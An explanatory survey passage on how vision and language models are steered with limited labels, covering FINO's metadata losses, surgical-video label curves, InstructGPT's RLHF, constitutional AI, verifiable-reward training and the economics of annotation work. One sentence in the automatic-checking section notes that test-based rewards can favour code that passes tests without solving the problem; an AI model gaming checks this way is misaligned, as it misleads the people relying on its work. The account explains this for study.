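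The other common way to add language is to connect the encoder to a language model, as Fan and colleagues did to test Web-DINO, so that a user can ask any question about a picture. But in both designs the frozen encoder produces the same features for a picture whatever the user asks, and words only affect how the rest of the system uses those features.

### Steering with place and time

Steering can also change the encoder itself. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who Needs Labels?* with metadata, the information a camera or laboratory records along with each image. Training on metadata counts as weakly supervised because nobody recorded it for that purpose. Their method, FINO, continues the image-only training of a 300-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder on pictures from a new field, and adds one loss for each kind of metadata that the researchers want to keep or suppress.

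For metadata with separate values, such as the antibody used to stain a cell, the loss is

L(x) = −log [ exp(cos(φ(x), pₘ)/τ) / Σₙ exp(cos(φ(x), pₙ)/τ) ]

where φ(x) is the representation of image x, m is the antibody used on it, and the sum runs over all antibodies. Each p is a slowly moving average of the representations of images that share an antibody. This is CLIP's row of similarities with averages in place of captions, so it doesn't need thousands of images per batch. For numbers such as a date, a small network predicts the value and the loss is its squared error.

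To suppress a factor, the program reverses the adjustment before it reaches the encoder. The part that guesses the factor is still trained to improve, while the encoder changes in whatever direction makes the guess worse. For wildlife photos, the team suppressed the time of day, presumably because it doesn't change which species is in the picture. For satellite pictures, they kept the region of the world and suppressed the year. They kept the antibody for cell images and the viewing angle for chest X-rays.

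They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its features. All scores are out of 100. The first two columns show F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The third shows accuracy in the region where the model does worst. The last shows how often a sick patient's X-ray scores higher than a healthy one's, where guessing would give 50.

| Method | Cell images | Wildlife | Satellite | Chest X-rays |
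|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on labels | 52.6 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3, more image-only training | 60.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 81.1 |
| FINO | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 81.7 |

FINO is best in every column, but on cells and X-rays most of the improvement comes from the extra unlabelled images, and metadata adds about a point or less. Metadata helps most on the satellite pictures, where it adds nearly five points. Gardès and colleagues also tried guiding the encoder on these pictures with the task's own labels, and got 48.3 to 48.5, no better than without guidance. The encoder apparently learned little from the training regions' labels that carried over to the hardest region.

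The cell dataset has 94,270 annotated images. With 1% of those labels, about 940 images, FINO's classifier scored 50.9 and fine-tuning scored 29.3. With 10%, FINO's classifier scored 57.0, higher than the 53.3 that fine-tuning reached with all the labels.

The title of the FINO paper slightly oversells the result, because although the encoder isn't trained on task labels, the researchers used labelled validation data to decide which metadata to keep and which to suppress. When they skipped this choice and kept everything, the results stayed about as good for cells and wildlife, but the whole gain disappeared on satellite pictures, which had 13 overlapping metadata fields. Cell type hurt the results whether they kept or suppressed it, because it was entangled with the antibody. A user of this method needs to know the subject well or have some labels to check against. The researchers also warn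 that keeping gender or geographic origin could make a model's accuracy uneven between groups.

### Some tasks need one video, others need many

The number of labels needed depends on the task. Maier (2026), in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*, summarises a study by Florian Philipp Stilz and colleagues, who built SURGE, a pair of encoders for surgical video. They started both encoders from DINOv3 and continued training them on images alone, using more than 30 million frames covering 132 procedures. They then froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers for 15 benchmarks, varying the labelled data from one video to the full training set.

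The larger encoder barely needed more than one annotated video for two kinds of task. It outlined the contents of a prostate operation with an overlap of 76.7% after one video, and the score hardly changed with eight. It recognised the phases of a gastric bypass with an F1 of 74.0 after one video, and that score then levelled off.

Recognising which instrument is doing what to which tissue took more labels. On prostate operations the score was 20.3 mAP with one video and about 38 with 14, rising by a roughly constant four to five points each time the number of videos doubled. If that trend held, a score of 50 would take about 85 videos. Judging whether a surgeon has a safe view before cutting near the bile duct also kept needing more labels, and of these tasks it is the one patients would care about most. Stilz and colleagues call this difference between tasks a reasoning gap and advise spending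 annotation money on the hard ones.

A linear classifier has little capacity, so its scores might level off early on any task. To test this, the team also trained more of the encoder, which raised the scores but left the shape of the curves unchanged. Maier suggests that the hard tasks' denser and more structured annotations could instead explain the pattern, and the data can't separate this from real difficulty. A single video may also contain hundreds of labelled frames, so the result is better evidence of how many operations an annotator must cover than of how many labels they must make.

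Prompting a general-purpose model doesn't yet replace those labels. *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* found that vision-language models with billions of parameters did poorly at naming surgical instruments in video, and that larger models and longer training brought diminishing gains.

Pretraining on unlabelled images from the right field reduces the number of labels needed. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise abnormal embryos using 5% of the labels, which covered roughly 168 animals. Image-only pretraining that included embryo pictures gave 70.2%, compared with 58.8% for the same method on ImageNet photos and 45.7% for no pretraining. Pretraining with ImageNet's labels gave only 27.1%, but two of the five training runs failed, so that figure probably understates that method's performance. The advantage of image-only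 pretraining shrank with more labels.

### Teaching a language model to follow instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, set the pattern for steering language models. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's models. The contractors wrote the earliest prompts, because people seldom typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3.

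Training had three steps. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Next, for a set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked several answers that models had written. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and its loss for a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b is

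L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in SigLIP's loss. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the penalty is 0.31. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgements, because one ordering of four answers supplies six such pairs.

In the last step, the language model generated answers to 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers in place of the contractors, so nobody had to label them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers with high scores.

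In the main test, contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

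This took far fewer labels than ImageNet's 1.28 million, though each one took more work. A likely reason is that the model needed to learn little about the world or language from the labels. GPT-3 could already summarise code and answer questions in several languages when prompted carefully. InstructGPT often did both on request, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The labels mainly trained the model to favour one of the many ways it could already continue a text.

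The kind of labels also mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Against a model trained only on the contractors' written answers, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, and the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27%. Most of OpenAI's customers wanted text written or ideas suggested, while the public collections consist largely of tasks with a short correct answer.

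Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT mostly follows the preferences of their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred its answers at about the same rate as those who had, but people hired in the same way may share the same tastes. The model showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it still invented facts and accepted questions with false premises.

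### Replacing the human answers

Models now write many of the examples that contractors once wrote. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) repeatedly showed an OpenAI model three examples of a task and asked for a fourth, using five different sets of three. Writing those 15 examples by hand takes about an hour. The model produced 68,478 new tasks with answers, and rewording the instructions brought the total to about 240,000.

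The researchers checked 200 of the tasks and found only 113, or 56.5%, correct. In most of the others, the answer was wrong or the input didn't match the instruction. On several benchmarks, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on this data still beat models trained on large hand-made collections. But the hour of labour understates the human work involved, because the 15 examples came from an existing human-made collection, and the model that wrote the rest had already been trained by OpenAI, with people's help, to follow instructions.

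Models can supply judgements as well as examples. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write a short list of principles instead of ranking answers to harmful requests. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training examples. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the reward model trains on these choices. The original version replaced human judgement only for harmfulness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

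This makes steering much faster to revise, because changing a principle takes minutes, while collecting new rankings takes weeks. A written principle doesn't cover every case, so the model has to interpret it. A mistaken interpretation will skew its judgements in the same direction, as a model's errors do when it labels images.

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, either by comparing a mathematics result with the known one or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning can then use the result as the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in early 2025, starting from a base model and using no human-written solutions. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so for the released model, R1, the company first fine-tuned on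 a small set of readable solutions.

Automatic checking still depends on people to write the problems, reference answers and tests. It also rewards any answer that passes, including code that satisfies the tests without solving the problem, so someone has to look for such cases. No program can check whether career advice is kind or whether a summary leaves out the main point. Human work has therefore moved towards writing principles, difficult problems and scoring rules, and towards checking the models that judge answers.

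### Steering through the pretraining text

All these methods correct a model after it has learned from the web. Developers can also remove unwanted documents before training. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 attempt in which researchers wrote a set of trigger phrases and used a language model to find documents that those phrases were likely to follow. A model trained on the remaining text produced less harmful text but predicted ordinary text slightly less well. Ouyang and colleagues also cite evidence that efforts to make models less toxic can leave them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because toxic passages and passages about those groups overlap in the data.

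Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data can be hard to undo, which is useful when the knowledge is dangerous. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well on unrelated tests and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so filtering does not control what a model will help with.

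Tagging marks training text instead of removing it. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each passage of pretraining text, for example for offensiveness, and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to write both kinds, and the user asked for the good kind by starting the prompt with its marker. This cut the rate of unwanted text up to tenfold and worked better than training on unmarked text and correcting the model later. The image generator trained with quality scores as an extra input uses the same idea.

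Both approaches need a classifier that can recognise what the developer wants to mark or remove. People usually have to label examples to train or check that classifier, but nobody has to read billions of documents.

### Who does the annotation now

Demand for human work on training data has grown even as models have taken over simple labelling. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million for its better-known rival Scale AI. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale.

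Labellers' pay varies widely with the kind of work. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through an outsourcing firm, took home less than 2 dollars an hour. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that US workers who rate the answers of Google's models for a contractor started at 16 dollars an hour, or 21 if they had specialist knowledge. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and bankers to write and grade tasks for AI companies, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than 85 dollars an hour on average and over 1.5 million dollars a day in total.

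The price per annotation has risen even more than the hourly rate. ImageNet's workers received about 2 cents for a yes-or-no vote on one photo. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a single annotation by a specialist, which AI companies buy to refine their models after pretraining, could cost as much as 100 dollars.
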